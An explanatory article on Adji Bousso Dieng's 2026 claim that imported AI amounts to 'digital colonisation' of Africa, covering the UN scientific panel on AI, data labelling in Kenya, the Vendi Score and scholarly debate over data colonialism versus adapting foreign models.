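# A UN panel scientist's warning that imported AI is a "digital colonisation" of Africa

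## The April 2026 interview and the UN panel

In early April 2026 Adji Bousso Dieng, a Senegalese computer scientist at Princeton University, told Radio France Internationale (RFI), France's public international broadcaster, that companies use African workers and African data to build artificial intelligence (AI) without paying fairly for either. Dieng called this "a form of digital colonisation". Two months earlier the UN General Assembly had appointed her to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts who assess research on AI for the UN's member states. RFI's article focused on that appointment, and some outlets that picked up the story mistook Dieng's opinion for the panel's.

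RFI interviewed Dieng in French and published an English adaptation. allAfrica, a website that distributes news about the continent, also carried the English version. It was out by 7 April, when the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, a research institute within the US Defense Department, included an extract in its daily press digest, *Africa Media Review for April 7, 2026*.

RFI's journalists wrote the article's opening, including the line about growing concern that AI "could deepen global inequalities", especially in Africa, where most systems are imported. They also wrote the summary sentence that Africa must develop its own AI or risk depending on others. Dieng goes on to make similar points, but neither statement is a quotation from her.

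Dieng said the most powerful AI systems learn mainly from Western material and so do not reflect the diversity of the world's populations. Africa, she said, needs "local AI systems built with local context". She also criticised how companies go to "countries like Kenya" to have data labelled. The work is poorly paid, she said, conditions are often unfair, workers risk exposure to traumatic content, and "there is no proper legal framework". Her last complaint was about data sovereignty, meaning a country's or community's control over how others collect, move and use its data. She said companies can use African data without compensation and "benefit without paying Africans for their work".

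The word "colonisation" covers only part of this. RFI had asked Dieng to define digital colonisation, and Dieng talked about labelling work in Kenya and the unpaid use of data. The Africa Center's extract leaves out the question, so the charge of colonisation seems to follow directly from the remark about Western data. On Dieng's definition, a hospital in Dakar is not a victim of digital colonisation just because it buys a foreign diagnostic system, even if the system suits its patients badly. The definition also excludes an African company that underpays its own labellers, however bad that conduct is. Whether imported AI works well in Africa and whether its makers treat Africans fairly are separate questions that need separate evidence, so Dieng could be right about one and wrong about the other.

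Dieng was also more careful than the headlines. She said that conditions are "often" not fair and that workers "can be" exposed to traumatic material. In the passage that circulated, she named no country other than Kenya, identified no company, and gave no wage.

### How companies build an AI model

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or "weights". Developers start with more or less random weights, then repeat the same steps an enormous number of times: they run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from what they wanted, and change the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The examples, which can be text, images or other material, are called training data. For a chatbot, they are mostly web pages, books and computer code. A model learns poorly whatever is scarce in its training data, which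 is why it matters to Dieng where the data come from. A model has far more to learn from in a language with many millions of web pages than in one that people speak every day but seldom write online.

Besides raw material, developers need data labelling, or annotation, in which people tag, rate or filter material so that a model can learn from it. A labeller might draw boxes around pedestrians in street photographs, transcribe a recording, or read two chatbot answers and mark the better one. Some labellers sort through descriptions and pictures of violence or sexual abuse, the traumatic content in Dieng's account, because a system needs many examples of such material to learn to recognise it. Most of this work needs a computer, an internet connection and a command of the right language. Labellers can do it thousands of kilometres from the developer, so companies can send it to wherever wages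 are low.

The other main ingredient is compute, the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run AI. Few organisations make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, mainly because training one takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The companies that can pay for this are mostly American or Chinese.

Some developers publish the weights of a finished model, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and train it further on their own data. With a closed model, customers send requests to computers that the developer controls, and usually pay by use. "Imported AI", meaning a system that people outside the user's country built and trained, can therefore be a service that a foreign company may withdraw or reprice at will, or an open-weight model that a university in Kampala keeps on its own server and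 retrains on recordings of Luganda. Dieng and RFI did not distinguish the two in the passage that circulated, but the difference matters because a user who already holds a copy of the weights is much harder to cut off.

### Dieng's career

Dieng comes from Kaolack, Senegal, according to TIME's profile, *Adji Bousso Dieng*. She earned a doctorate at Columbia University and joined Princeton in 2021. Sharlach (2021), in *Adji Bousso Dieng on AI, breaking barriers, and computing as empowerment*, reported that she was the first Black woman on the faculty in the engineering school's 100-year history and the first Black member of the computer science faculty. At Princeton she leads Vertaix, a research group that works on AI and the natural sciences. She also founded and presides over The Africa I Know, a nonprofit that encourages young Africans to pursue careers in science and technology, according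 to *Adji Bousso Dieng*, a profile by Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic foundation that made her a fellow in 2022.

Dieng is a specialist in how training data shape a model, but she speaks about pay and working conditions in Nairobi as an informed observer. Her statements about those conditions need support from people who have studied the work directly.

Both profiles, which are some years old, also list a research post at Google; TIME places it at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. So Dieng has worked for one of the large companies that build the imported systems she criticises.

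### Why the UN created the panel

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which finished its work in 2024 with the report *Governing AI for Humanity*. According to the UN's published Q&A on the panel, the advisory body proposed a standing scientific panel and a global dialogue among governments.

The advisers had found a gap in who takes part in making rules for AI. They checked which states had joined each of seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN, including the AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. They found that 118 countries were party to none of them, most in the Global South (the UN's usual term for developing countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America). Only seven countries were party to all seven, but one of the texts was a statement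 by G7 ministers, so no more than seven could have been. This limit doesn't affect the figure of 118, but that figure counts only memberships, and a state can belong to an initiative and have little influence on it.

Member states took up both proposals in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in September 2024. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which established the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. No state insisted on a vote, so the resolution passed by consensus, though the United States cast the only vote against another text that day, on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

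The UN ran an open call for panel members from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat. According to the *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three bodies reviewed the candidates: the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), its education, science and culture agency (UNESCO) and its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The selection had to balance expertise with region, gender and level of development, and no more than two members could share a nationality. On 4 February 2026, Guterres announced the names of the 19 women and 21 men selected.

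### The vote of February 2026

On 12 February, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the panel's 40 members, which ought to have been a formality. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 member states did not vote.

The United States objected to the panel itself. Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission, called it "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the US representative urged the organisation to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The complaint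 about regulation is misplaced if taken literally, since the panel has no power to regulate. It is stronger as a worry about influence, because an assessment that 193 governments receive at the same time can affect the laws they later write, and many of the companies that would have to comply are based in the United States.

Ukraine abstained for a narrower reason. Its representative supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, citing that person's links with a leading state-owned bank. The UN's account of the meeting gives no reason for Paraguay's or Tunisia's position.

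Several developing countries wanted from the panel something close to what Dieng would ask for two months later. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called for their "fair inclusion" in shaping AI governance and regretted that anyone had requested a vote. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use and make AI) as a "core issue". Iran's representative asked that the panel listen to developing countries. These requests do not bind the panel, whose members choose their own subjects.

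The United Kingdom's representative raised a procedural point relevant to Dieng's interview, urging the new members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. The European Union stressed that the 40 members serve "in their personal capacity". They speak for neither their governments nor their employers, and Dieng was not speaking for the other 39 in the interview.

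### What the panel may do, and who sits on it

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Their terms run until 11 February 2029.

The panel's main task is an annual report that synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, for presentation at the Global Dialogue. It may also write shorter thematic briefs on subjects of its choice, form working groups, consult outside experts and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Military uses of AI are outside its remit. UN staff support the panel, but the United Nations does not review or approve its findings. The UN says the analysis should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the panel may report research showing that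 data workers in a given country lack legal protection, but it has no mandate to tell that country to pass a labour law.

Press reports often compared the panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Both assess research and leave policy to governments. But the IPCC's members are governments, which approve the summaries of its reports line by line. The AI panel is made up of 40 individuals, and governments do not approve its work. This leaves its members freer to write what they think, but governments can more easily ignore the result because they haven't approved it.

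Dieng is Senegalese but works in the United States, at Princeton. Aleksandra Korolova, a computer scientist at Princeton, is also on the panel, according to Princeton University's *Two Computer Scientists Named to U.N. Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* identified another member, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, as Ethiopian; he works in Kenya, where he leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab. Guterres's list also included one person each from Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. IDRC, Canada's agency for research in developing countries, counts three of the 40 panel members as research partners in Artificial Intelligence for Development, a programme it runs with the British foreign ministry.

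Dieng and Tadesse illustrate the problem that Dieng describes. Dieng works at an American university, and Tadesse, though based in Kenya, works for an American company. Joëlle Barral, the panel member from France, also works for a large technology company, as a senior research director at Google DeepMind. As a safeguard, every member must declare any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict.

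### How the interview spread

Most of the coverage was repetition. The news aggregator inkl carried RFI's full text. On 13 April the Ethiopian newspaper Capital Ethiopia published *AI is fuelling the 'Digital Colonisation' of Africa, warns UN Scientist* (2026), which matches the Africa Center's extract from six days earlier word for word, including the ellipses. The term "UN Scientist" in the headline is a little imprecise because it suggests someone on the UN's staff, while Dieng is a Princeton professor with a role in a UN body.

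The Nigerian site Brandcom went much further and presented the warning as the panel's own. *AI Set To Fuel Africa's Digital Colonization, UN Panel Warns* (2026) opens by saying that a UN panel "has issued a stark warning", and ends by attributing to the panel the view that Africa's enthusiasm for AI could "entrench subjugation". The panel had issued no such warning. When Brandcom published the article on 7 April, the panel had been working for five weeks and had released nothing. Its first publication, the preliminary report, came out on 1 July. Brandcom also wrote that the Assembly had approved the panel "last month", but the Assembly had created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026.

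Smaller changes in the same article matter as much in weighing the charge. Dieng spoke of companies that go to Kenya for labelling. Brandcom wrote of "Kenyan firms" whose workers label traumatic content, which moves the blame from the foreign customer to the local employer. It also changed "a form of digital colonisation" to "digital colonization". Dieng never argued that Africans should keep away from AI, and Brandcom did keep her call for "practical collaboration across the continent in technology", which the shorter extracts had dropped, along with the promise of AI for health, farming and jobs.

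Insight Ghana's undated article *Senegalese AI expert urges Global South to build its own artificial intelligence* makes neither mistake. It credits the argument to Dieng alone and describes the panel separately. It presents her argument as one about dependence and bias, and does not use the word "colonisation" or mention Kenya or pay. It contains no direct quotes and does not name RFI. Someone who read only this article would learn that Dieng wants African countries to build their own systems, but not that she had accused anyone of exploitation.

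No government, technology company or fellow panel member appears to have answered Dieng in public. Most of the limited response consisted of one abridged text repeated in several places. This is little evidence of whether she is right, but it does mean that the companies in question have not disputed her account of pay and conditions, and that nobody has pressed her to support it.

The closest thing to a colleague's view came in September, when UN News interviewed Tadesse in Nairobi. In the interview, reprinted by Global Issues as *Africa needs its own AI solutions, not borrowed ones, says expert* (2026), Tadesse argues that African countries should identify the problems they need to solve before choosing the technology, infrastructure and data. This overlaps with Dieng's call for local systems, but it focuses on users' needs rather than the treatment of workers, which is the basis of Dieng's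 charge. There is no sign that Tadesse meant it as a reply.

The same week, the prime minister of the Bahamas, Philip Davis, told the General Assembly that the world was witnessing "colonisation by data", which "does not arrive with ships and flags", according to IANS's *UN hears warning of 'colonisation by data'* (2026). Davis was talking about digital platforms, which he said could take information from developing societies and give them back versions of their identity shaped elsewhere. His wording is close to Dieng's, but nothing links the speech to her interview, and both drew on language already in use. More than two years before Dieng spoke to RFI, another Senegalese expert, Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, warned in UN News' *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa* (2024) of a new colonisation of the continent if foreign companies kept feeding on African data without involving local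 people.

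## The case that it is a form of colonisation

The extracts that newspapers carried in April contain Dieng's conclusion but only part of the argument for it. In the full RFI interview the argument has five steps:

1. A few firms control AI.
2. Their models learn mainly from Western data.
3. Africa supplies cheap labour for these models, along with data that the firms do not pay for.
4. Africa buys back the finished product.
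5. Africa is therefore repeating its history with natural resources.

The first four steps are factual claims, and any could be false while the others are true. The last is a comparison with colonial trade, in which Africa exported minerals and crops cheaply and imported goods that European factories had made from them.

Dieng's complaints about Western data and unpaid African data are compatible, but the first weakens the second for general chatbots. If African text is only a small part of what a chatbot learns from, it probably accounts for only a small part of the chatbot's value, and companies owe African writers correspondingly little. Labelling is separate from text, and a worker in Nairobi may spend all day rating answers in American English. The complaint about unpaid data is stronger for products built from records about Africans, such as phone records and medical scans, which matter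 a great deal to a company that sells loans or diagnoses in Africa.

Data also differ from copper because they can be copied. A tonne of ore that leaves Zambia is gone, but a recording of someone speaking Wolof can be on servers in California and Dakar at the same time. A worker's hours are more like ore, because nobody gets them back. The phrase "buys back" also needs qualifying, because many chatbots have free versions and anyone can download an open-weight model without paying, although running a large one takes expensive equipment. The comparison works best as a description of trade, in which cheap inputs go out, expensive products come in and most of the profit stays abroad.

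As a remedy, Dieng asked for practical cooperation between African countries rather than slogans about sovereignty. Emmanuel Elolo Agbenonwossi, a consultant who contributed to Guinea's national AI strategy, gave a commercial reason for cooperation in Ecofin Agency's *Africa Risks Becoming a Testing Ground, Not a Builder* (2026). He said no serious investor will commit much money to a country where fewer than 500,000 people are online, but the West African bloc ECOWAS offers a market of 400 million. Dieng is also optimistic about what AI can do for science, which her own research group studies.

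### Repetition, bias and the Vendi Score

Dieng also raised a technical concern about today's systems. She told RFI that AI becomes repetitive and biased when it looks for one "best" answer.

A language model can exaggerate whatever is most common in its training data. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the probabilities reflect how often similar words appeared in those data. Suppose that 70 of every 100 descriptions of weddings in the data include a white dress. A model that always picks the most likely answer will describe a white dress every time. Chatbots usually add some randomness when they choose words, which reduces the effect.

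At this point RFI's English text mentions a "20-10 score". This is probably a mishearing of the Vendi Score, a measure of diversity that Dieng devised with Dan Friedman, also of Princeton. In French, "Vendi" sounds much like "vingt-dix", or "twenty-ten".

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposes a single number for how varied a collection is, whether it contains molecules, pictures or sentences. The idea comes from ecology, where diversity can be measured as the effective number of species. A forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of ten. If one species makes up nearly all the trees, the number is close to one, even though the other nine are still there.

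Chatbot answers don't come sorted into species, so Friedman and Dieng used similarity instead. The user chooses a function that gives any two items a similarity, typically between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). For n items this produces a table, K, with n rows and n columns. The next step is to divide every entry by n and calculate the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which show how far the items spread out in independent directions. The eigenvalues are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can play the part of the species' shares of the forest. The Vendi Score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a set of shares is spread:

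VS = exp(−(λ₁ log λ₁ + λ₂ log λ₂ + … + λₙ log λₙ))

Two chatbot answers with a similarity of 0.5 count as about 1.75 distinct answers. Their similarity table has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, which become 0.5 and 0.25 after division by two. The eigenvalues of the divided table are the sum and difference of those numbers, 0.75 and 0.25. The entropy of the eigenvalues is about 0.56, and the exponential of that is about 1.75. The two answers would count as 2 if they had nothing in common, 1.22 at a similarity of 0.9, and 1 if they were identical.

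A common older method averages the differences between items, but this average rises little once a collection is fairly varied. It is 0.5 for two equally common and completely different kinds of item, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. The Vendi Scores for the same collections are 2, 4 and 8. Friedman and Dieng also applied their score to generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, and found that a generator could produce every category in its training set and still be less diverse than that set. Counting categories would not detect this kind of repetition.

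This supports Dieng's claim that models can become repetitive, but it does little to support the claim about bias, because the score doesn't depend on whose material dominates. Ninety copies of a French text and ten of an unrelated Senegalese one score about 1.38, and swapping the proportions gives the same score. Ten distinct European wedding customs would score far higher than one European custom and one Senegalese.

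The Vendi Score also depends heavily on the similarity function. A chatbot might describe the same white-dress wedding in a hundred different ways. The score would be high if the function compared wording, but very low if it compared customs. The score also doesn't measure quality, since random gibberish is very diverse, and Friedman and Dieng say users need a separate measure for that. Someone could use the score to test whether a chatbot flattens African cultures, but they would first have to decide which differences matter, and would probably need to ask Africans.

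### Seydina Moussa Ndiaye's warnings

Ndiaye served on the 38-member advisory body that proposed the UN panel. In January 2024 he told UN News, "The biggest threat for me is colonization".

Ndiaye's main fear was that multinationals would impose their products across the continent and leave no room for local ones. He said that most data generated in Africa belong to companies whose infrastructure is outside the continent, and that most African AI experts work outside it too. He also worried that companies would use Africans as guinea pigs for risky technology, including chips implanted in people. That last fear was speculative, and he offered no example. Like Dieng, he also saw benefits, such as help for understaffed health services. He did not mention data labelling.

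Ndiaye returned to the subject on 24 September in Democracy Now!'s *Colonial AI* (2026). He said colonialism had historically involved control of resources, knowledge and the "terms of exchange", and that he saw all three forms of control in African AI.

Ndiaye's definition is much broader than Dieng's. If a foreign company started paying Kenyan labellers well, protecting them from traumatic material and buying its African data at a fair price, the colonisation would be over under Dieng's definition but might continue under Ndiaye's, because the company would still own the model and decide what to charge for it. The broader definition covers more of what worries people about imported AI, but also a good deal of ordinary trade between rich and poor countries, where the richer side often sets the terms.

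Senegal's president, Diomaye Faye, has since made part of this argument. In late September 2026 he said that AI systems are not neutral because they "were fed elsewhere", Koussa reported from Dakar in *Intelligence artificielle*. Faye urged young Senegalese to shape their own digital history.

### Digital colonialism, data colonialism and algorithmic colonisation

Scholars had been making versions of this argument for years, and Michael Kwet's is the closest to Dieng's. In *Digital colonialism*, Kwet (2019) used South Africa as a case study to argue that American multinationals dominate the country by controlling software, hardware and network connections, and extract wealth from it through rent and surveillance. In a later essay with the same title, Kwet defined the term as the use of digital technology to dominate another country or territory politically, economically or socially.

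That essay contains nearly every step of Dieng's comparison with natural resources, in which foreign companies take in data as raw material, process it and sell services back to the public that supplied it. Kwet counted the people who annotate AI data in China and Africa among the exploited workers. He also described a feedback loop where the company with the most data builds the best service, attracts more users and so gets more data. If he is right, local competitors will fall further behind even if nobody treats them unfairly.

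Kwet's best example is schools. When he wrote the essay, Microsoft was the leading supplier to South African education, with contracts in at least five of the nine provincial departments. It trained teachers to use its software and supplied tablets to universities. Pupils who learn on one company's programs tend to keep using them, and Kwet suggested that some would become developers who prefer them. Microsoft had also approached the national department with a proposal to collect data on pupils from the start of school and, if they kept their accounts, into adulthood. Kwet takes the case as evidence of colonialism, but all this went through ordinary contracts with an elected government, so a critic could just as easily use it to show that South Africa chose its supplier.

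In *Data colonialism* (2018), the communications scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias put forward a different theory, that companies appropriate human life itself by turning what people do, say and buy into data they can profit from. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021), they compared this with the seizure of land, resources and labour with which historical colonialism began. Jim Thatcher and colleagues had used "data colonialism" in 2016 as a metaphor for a capitalist process, but Couldry and Mejias mean it literally. They argue that colonial plunder paid for industrial capitalism, and that the taking of data may likewise be making possible whatever comes next.

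They also criticised Kwet for saying little about Chinese technology companies in Africa, and wrote that his account could be redescribed as "global surveillance capitalism" in a neo-colonial setting. ("Surveillance capitalism" is Shoshana Zuboff's name for the business of profiting from personal data.) Their point about China has become more important, since a warning about American firms alone leaves out some of the main suppliers of imported AI. But using their own theory to defend Dieng has a drawback. If companies colonise everyone whose data they take, then Americans are colonised too, and it is unclear what is special about Africa.

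Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that governments drove traditional colonialism by force, while companies now pursue similar domination by selling "AI solutions" to social problems. Facebook announced in 2016 that it would map the population density of most of Africa from satellite images and population data. Birhane wrote that in doing so the company gave itself the authority to decide what counts as knowledge about the continent's people.

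Birhane also argued that imports crowd out local products. She quoted a claim that Nigeria imports 90 per cent of the software it uses, which leaves local programmers to write add-ons for foreign packages. The figure comes from an advocacy group and covers all software, so it is weak evidence about AI. It also doesn't show that imports hold back local companies, because a country with few software companies will import a lot whatever the cause.

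Her section on digital lending is more persuasive, and it fits Dieng's point about unpaid data. Loan apps in Kenya collect people's browsing history, contacts with others and locations to decide who may borrow. Two of the most prominent, Branch and Tala, operate from California. Borrowers supply the data and pay interest on the loans, but have no share in the scoring model built from their behaviour. Birhane's other example, the Kenyan telecoms company Safaricom, fits the argument less neatly. Britain's Vodafone controlled 40 per cent of the shares and the Kenyan government owned 35 per cent, so a good part of the profit that Birhane calls extraction went to the Kenyan state.

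Birhane objected to a business model in which large companies impose their own values and interests and stifle alternatives. She said she was not rejecting AI, or even AI from the West. She praised a Kenyan researcher's model for spotting disease in cassava plants. By her reasoning, that model is no less African for using methods from abroad.

Other writers have applied the idea more broadly than Dieng. Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, counted the energy and natural resources that AI consumes as part of "AI colonialism", and Pope Leo XIV used the word "colonialism" about the AI industry's power in an encyclical in May 2026.

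### Whether "colonisation" is the right word

The obvious objection to calling imported AI colonisation is that no one has conquered the countries importing it. African countries govern themselves, and their ministries sign the contracts for imported AI and can decline to renew them. Karen Hao, a journalist who has done much to popularise the comparison, conceded part of this in MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022), writing that it would belittle past traumas to equate what AI companies do with the violence of colonial rule.

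Quinn Slobodian, a historian at Boston University, has written the fullest criticism, in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* (2026). An empire in the classic sense is a large, expanding state that rules different peoples through hierarchy, and most historians think the form is extinct. Poor countries have worried about the power of multinational companies for decades, and Slobodian says that calling that power an empire "does no harm, but it also adds little analytically". He points out that people under colonial rule could hardly miss it, while most people never notice companies harvesting their data. Users also get things they enjoy in return, which makes it hard to describe them simply as victims.

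Some of Slobodian's objections don't apply to Dieng's argument. Slobodian is thinking largely of users in rich countries. More than half of Americans own stocks, directly or through their pensions, so many of the people whose data technology companies take also share in the profits. A labeller in Nairobi very probably doesn't, and is also aware of doing the work. On both points Kenya looks more like a colony than the United States does, and Dieng's narrow charge holds up better than the general theory that Slobodian was attacking.

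Another worry is that talk of colonisation overlooks what Africans themselves do. Antonio Casilli, who studies digital labour, warned in 2017 of a "neocolonialism pitfall", as Couldry and Mejias reported. The mistake is to treat every unequal relationship between countries as colonial, and former colonies as places where nobody acts or changes anything. Andrea Pollio's book on Nairobi, *Silicon Elsewhere*, raises a similar issue. According to a review in positions politics, Pollio finds openings for homegrown technology in the city's dealings with Chinese companies and investors, which others describe as neocolonialism.

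Guinea had more say over its AI strategy than a colony would have had, but it still needed foreign donors. Agbenonwossi told Ecofin Agency that to reduce African AI strategies to "imported agendas would be inaccurate". The team behind Guinea's strategy held 78 consultations with ministries, universities, regulators, telecoms operators and development agencies. When foreign donors wanted a three-year plan, the Guineans thought that made little sense and proposed ten years. But Agbenonwossi also found more than 45 active strategies in the country, often overlapping and each tied to a different donor, and said that donors will go on shaping priorities until African states can pay for their own.

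Defenders of the word reply that colonial economies also worked through contracts and dependence. Slobodian's own history supports this. Chartered companies helped build the first European overseas empires, and later empires ruled through local authorities and bought goods from local middlemen, known as compradors. A Kenyan outsourcing firm that hires labellers for an American client closely resembles a comprador. Colonial consent could also be a formality. Spanish conquerors read out a proclamation, the Requerimiento, that offered people a choice between submission and enslavement in a language they did not understand. Couldry and Mejias compare it with the terms and conditions that internet users accept without reading.

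The reply shows that colonialism can involve contracts, but not that contracts amount to colonialism when there is no force behind them. Colonial contracts usually did have force behind them, and Kwet's own list of colonial methods includes forts and gunboats. If Senegal cancelled its subscription to a foreign chatbot, no country would send warships. The milder threat is that companies will leave, which Slobodian mentions as a long-standing fear of poorer countries. That threat constrains a government that wants to raise labellers' wages, since the work can move to another country quickly, but governments all over the world face the same constraint with one industry or another.

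Couldry and Mejias (2026) answered Slobodian directly in *AI's Colonial Reckoning* on 1 December. They agreed that capitalism still orders the world and said they were tracing the colonial continuities within it. They reduced colonialism to two principles: a drive to seize vast assets around the world for the benefit of elites, and a mindset that justifies the seizure. This definition leaves out territory, force and foreign rule, the things Slobodian says are missing. It also makes colonial subjects of the musicians, film-makers and novelists, many of them American, whose work companies have used to train AI. It therefore keeps the word but drops most of what made it a charge about Africa in particular.

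Dieng calls imported AI "a form of" colonisation, so she needs to show only a resemblance. There is one in the pattern of trade and in who keeps the profits, but much less of one in who holds political power. Her definition concerns what companies take from Africa, so the objection that African governments choose to import AI is weaker than it seems. A ministry in Nairobi that buys a chatbot has not thereby agreed to anything on behalf of the people who labelled its data. The better objection concerns Dieng's remark to RFI that labellers in Kenya lack a proper legal framework. Most Kenyans had no say in their labour laws under British rule, but today they elect a parliament that could create that framework.

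Most of the argument does not depend on the word "colonisation". Whether a few firms control AI, and whether their models learn mainly from Western data, are questions of evidence. So are the claims about low wages and unpaid data, which "exploitation" would describe well enough if they are true. The claim that Africa buys back the finished product would still be a point about dependence on foreign suppliers. Only the last step needs to change. It would compare two patterns of trade without implying that foreigners rule or that Africans have had no choice. Foreign companies would also share some of the blame with the governments that could regulate them.

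Dieng's remedy doesn't depend on the word either. Slobodian, who would rather people stopped using it, suggests that governments in the Global South coordinate to protect their autonomy, in a "Silicon Bandung" named after the 1955 conference of Asian and African states. That is close to the cooperation Dieng asked for, though she was talking about Africa rather than the whole Global South.

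## The case for adapting or adopting foreign AI

Dieng wants African countries to have AI systems of their own. Other people who work on AI in Africa care less about where a system comes from. Some argue that a system should fit the problem, and that adapting a foreign model is often the cheapest way to achieve this. Others put speed first, arguing that clinics and schools could use foreign AI now and would lose out by waiting for a local product.

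### Tadesse's starting point

Tadesse, a member of the UN panel who leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, makes the argument from fit. He is one of eight Africans among the panel's 40 members, according to *Priorities for Africa*, a policy brief by Tombe and Kilungu for the Stimson Center in Washington.

In his September 2026 interview with UN News, Tadesse said, "It is important to ask ourselves what problems we want to solve first". He would choose the technology only after that. A health ministry that took this advice might start with the problem of nurses missing the early signs of cervical cancer. It would then require a tool that runs on a cheap phone, works without a connection and recognises the disease in local patients. A foreign model that met these requirements after some retraining would do, and so would a Kenyan one. Tadesse did not say outright that a model's origin is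 unimportant, but it is not among the things he would ask about.

The UN News headline, which says that Africa needs its own AI solutions, "not borrowed ones", sounds more like Dieng than Tadesse. None of the quotations makes that strong a claim. The closest is the journalist's opening paraphrase, that Africa should solve its own challenges rather than copy other regions' systems and priorities. Whitehead (2026), in *UN AI Panel Member*, covered the same interview for the news site iAfrica under a headline about starting with the problem and not the technology, which fits Tadesse's words better.

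Tadesse and Dieng agree that Africa should not take its priorities from elsewhere, and both want African countries to work together. Tadesse warned against "each starting from scratch". They differ over technology companies, which Tadesse named among the partners Africa should work with, alongside governments, universities and donors. Dieng described companies that take African labour and data without paying properly. Tadesse did not mention wages, labellers or compensation for data, so a system could pass his test and still depend on labelling that Dieng would call exploitative.

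Microsoft sells cloud computing and AI services, so it benefits when governments don't restrict suppliers by nationality. That doesn't make Tadesse wrong, and running a lab in Nairobi has presumably taught him more about what works there than most people in this debate know. But Microsoft's interest is a reason to look for the same argument from someone with a smaller financial stake.

### The World Bank's "small AI"

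The World Bank, which lends to developing countries, has made a fuller version of the argument. Christine Zhenwei Qiang and Yan Liu wrote the overview of the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, which came out that November. They contrast "big AI", the large general models that many developing countries cannot afford, with "small AI", which does a narrow range of tasks in a particular setting. Small AI needs less data, often runs on a laptop or phone, and can work offline. It does not have to be local in origin. Their definition includes existing models, open-source or proprietary, that someone has customised for a specific job. (The bank is not entirely independent of the suppliers either: the report thanks Microsoft and Meta for their input.)

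Most of their examples are modest. Kenya's Nuru app identifies crop diseases from photographs without an internet connection. A Ghanaian start-up texts farmers local weather forecasts so they know when to plant. Rori, a maths tutor in Ghana built on 500 short lessons, costs $5 per pupil a year. Pupils use Rori through WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, so even a system made for Ghanaian children can rely on an American company.

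Adapting a model is cheap because most of the training has already been done. A developer can continue training a finished model on a much smaller set of local examples, such as photographs of diseased leaves from Kenyan farms. Another method leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives it local documents to consult when it answers, such as a country's treatment guidelines. In August 2026, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argued that the concentration of AI in a few companies makes other countries dependent but also lets them customise advanced models without spending billions of dollars to create them.

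The same economists recommend that countries first adopt existing tools, then adapt them, and only later try to advance the technology by building frontier models. They expect the biggest benefits to come from adapting, and they consider building frontier models unrealistic for most developing countries in the near future. Like Dieng, they think importing tools is "not enough", because a tool trained in rich countries may give advice that does not suit local norms, but they differ from her on the remedy.

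Qiang and Liu concede that small AI is "less accurate and scalable" than the large models. The lower accuracy may not matter much in a maths tutor, but it could be serious in an app that helps nurses in South Sudan make diagnoses, another of their examples.

In June 2024, Kenyans showed how useful a tool can be when it fits the problem, whoever made the underlying technology. The government had proposed a finance bill that would raise taxes on everyday necessities. Tombe and Kilungu recount that developers built a chatbot called Finance Bill GPT, which took people through the 300-page text clause by clause. The name suggests it used an OpenAI model, though they do not identify the model. In the same dispute, networks of accounts pushed pro-government hashtags with AI-generated pictures. Those tools also fitted their users' purpose, so fit alone does not make a system good for the public.

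Some people who favour practical tools still want Africa to build some of the underlying models. In *Africa should build tech the world really needs*, a column in the Kenyan newspaper The Star, Okumu (2025) called an African version of ChatGPT "a misallocation of scarce resources", but argued that Africa needs foundational models, the general models that others adapt, for its own languages and contexts. Okumu describes these as infrastructure rather than symbols, and predicts that a radiology assistant reliable enough for a Kenyan county hospital would find users in South Asia and Latin America. *AI is not Africa's savior*, a commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, is more doubtful. It argues that there is too little data and infrastructure to build a large language model for every African language, and that small language models suited to mobile phones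 may be more useful.

### What adapting a model cannot change

An adapted model still depends on its original developer's choices about which languages to include, which answers to discourage and what the licence permits. Further training can correct some of this, but a few thousand sentences of Wolof will not teach a model as much as many millions would have.

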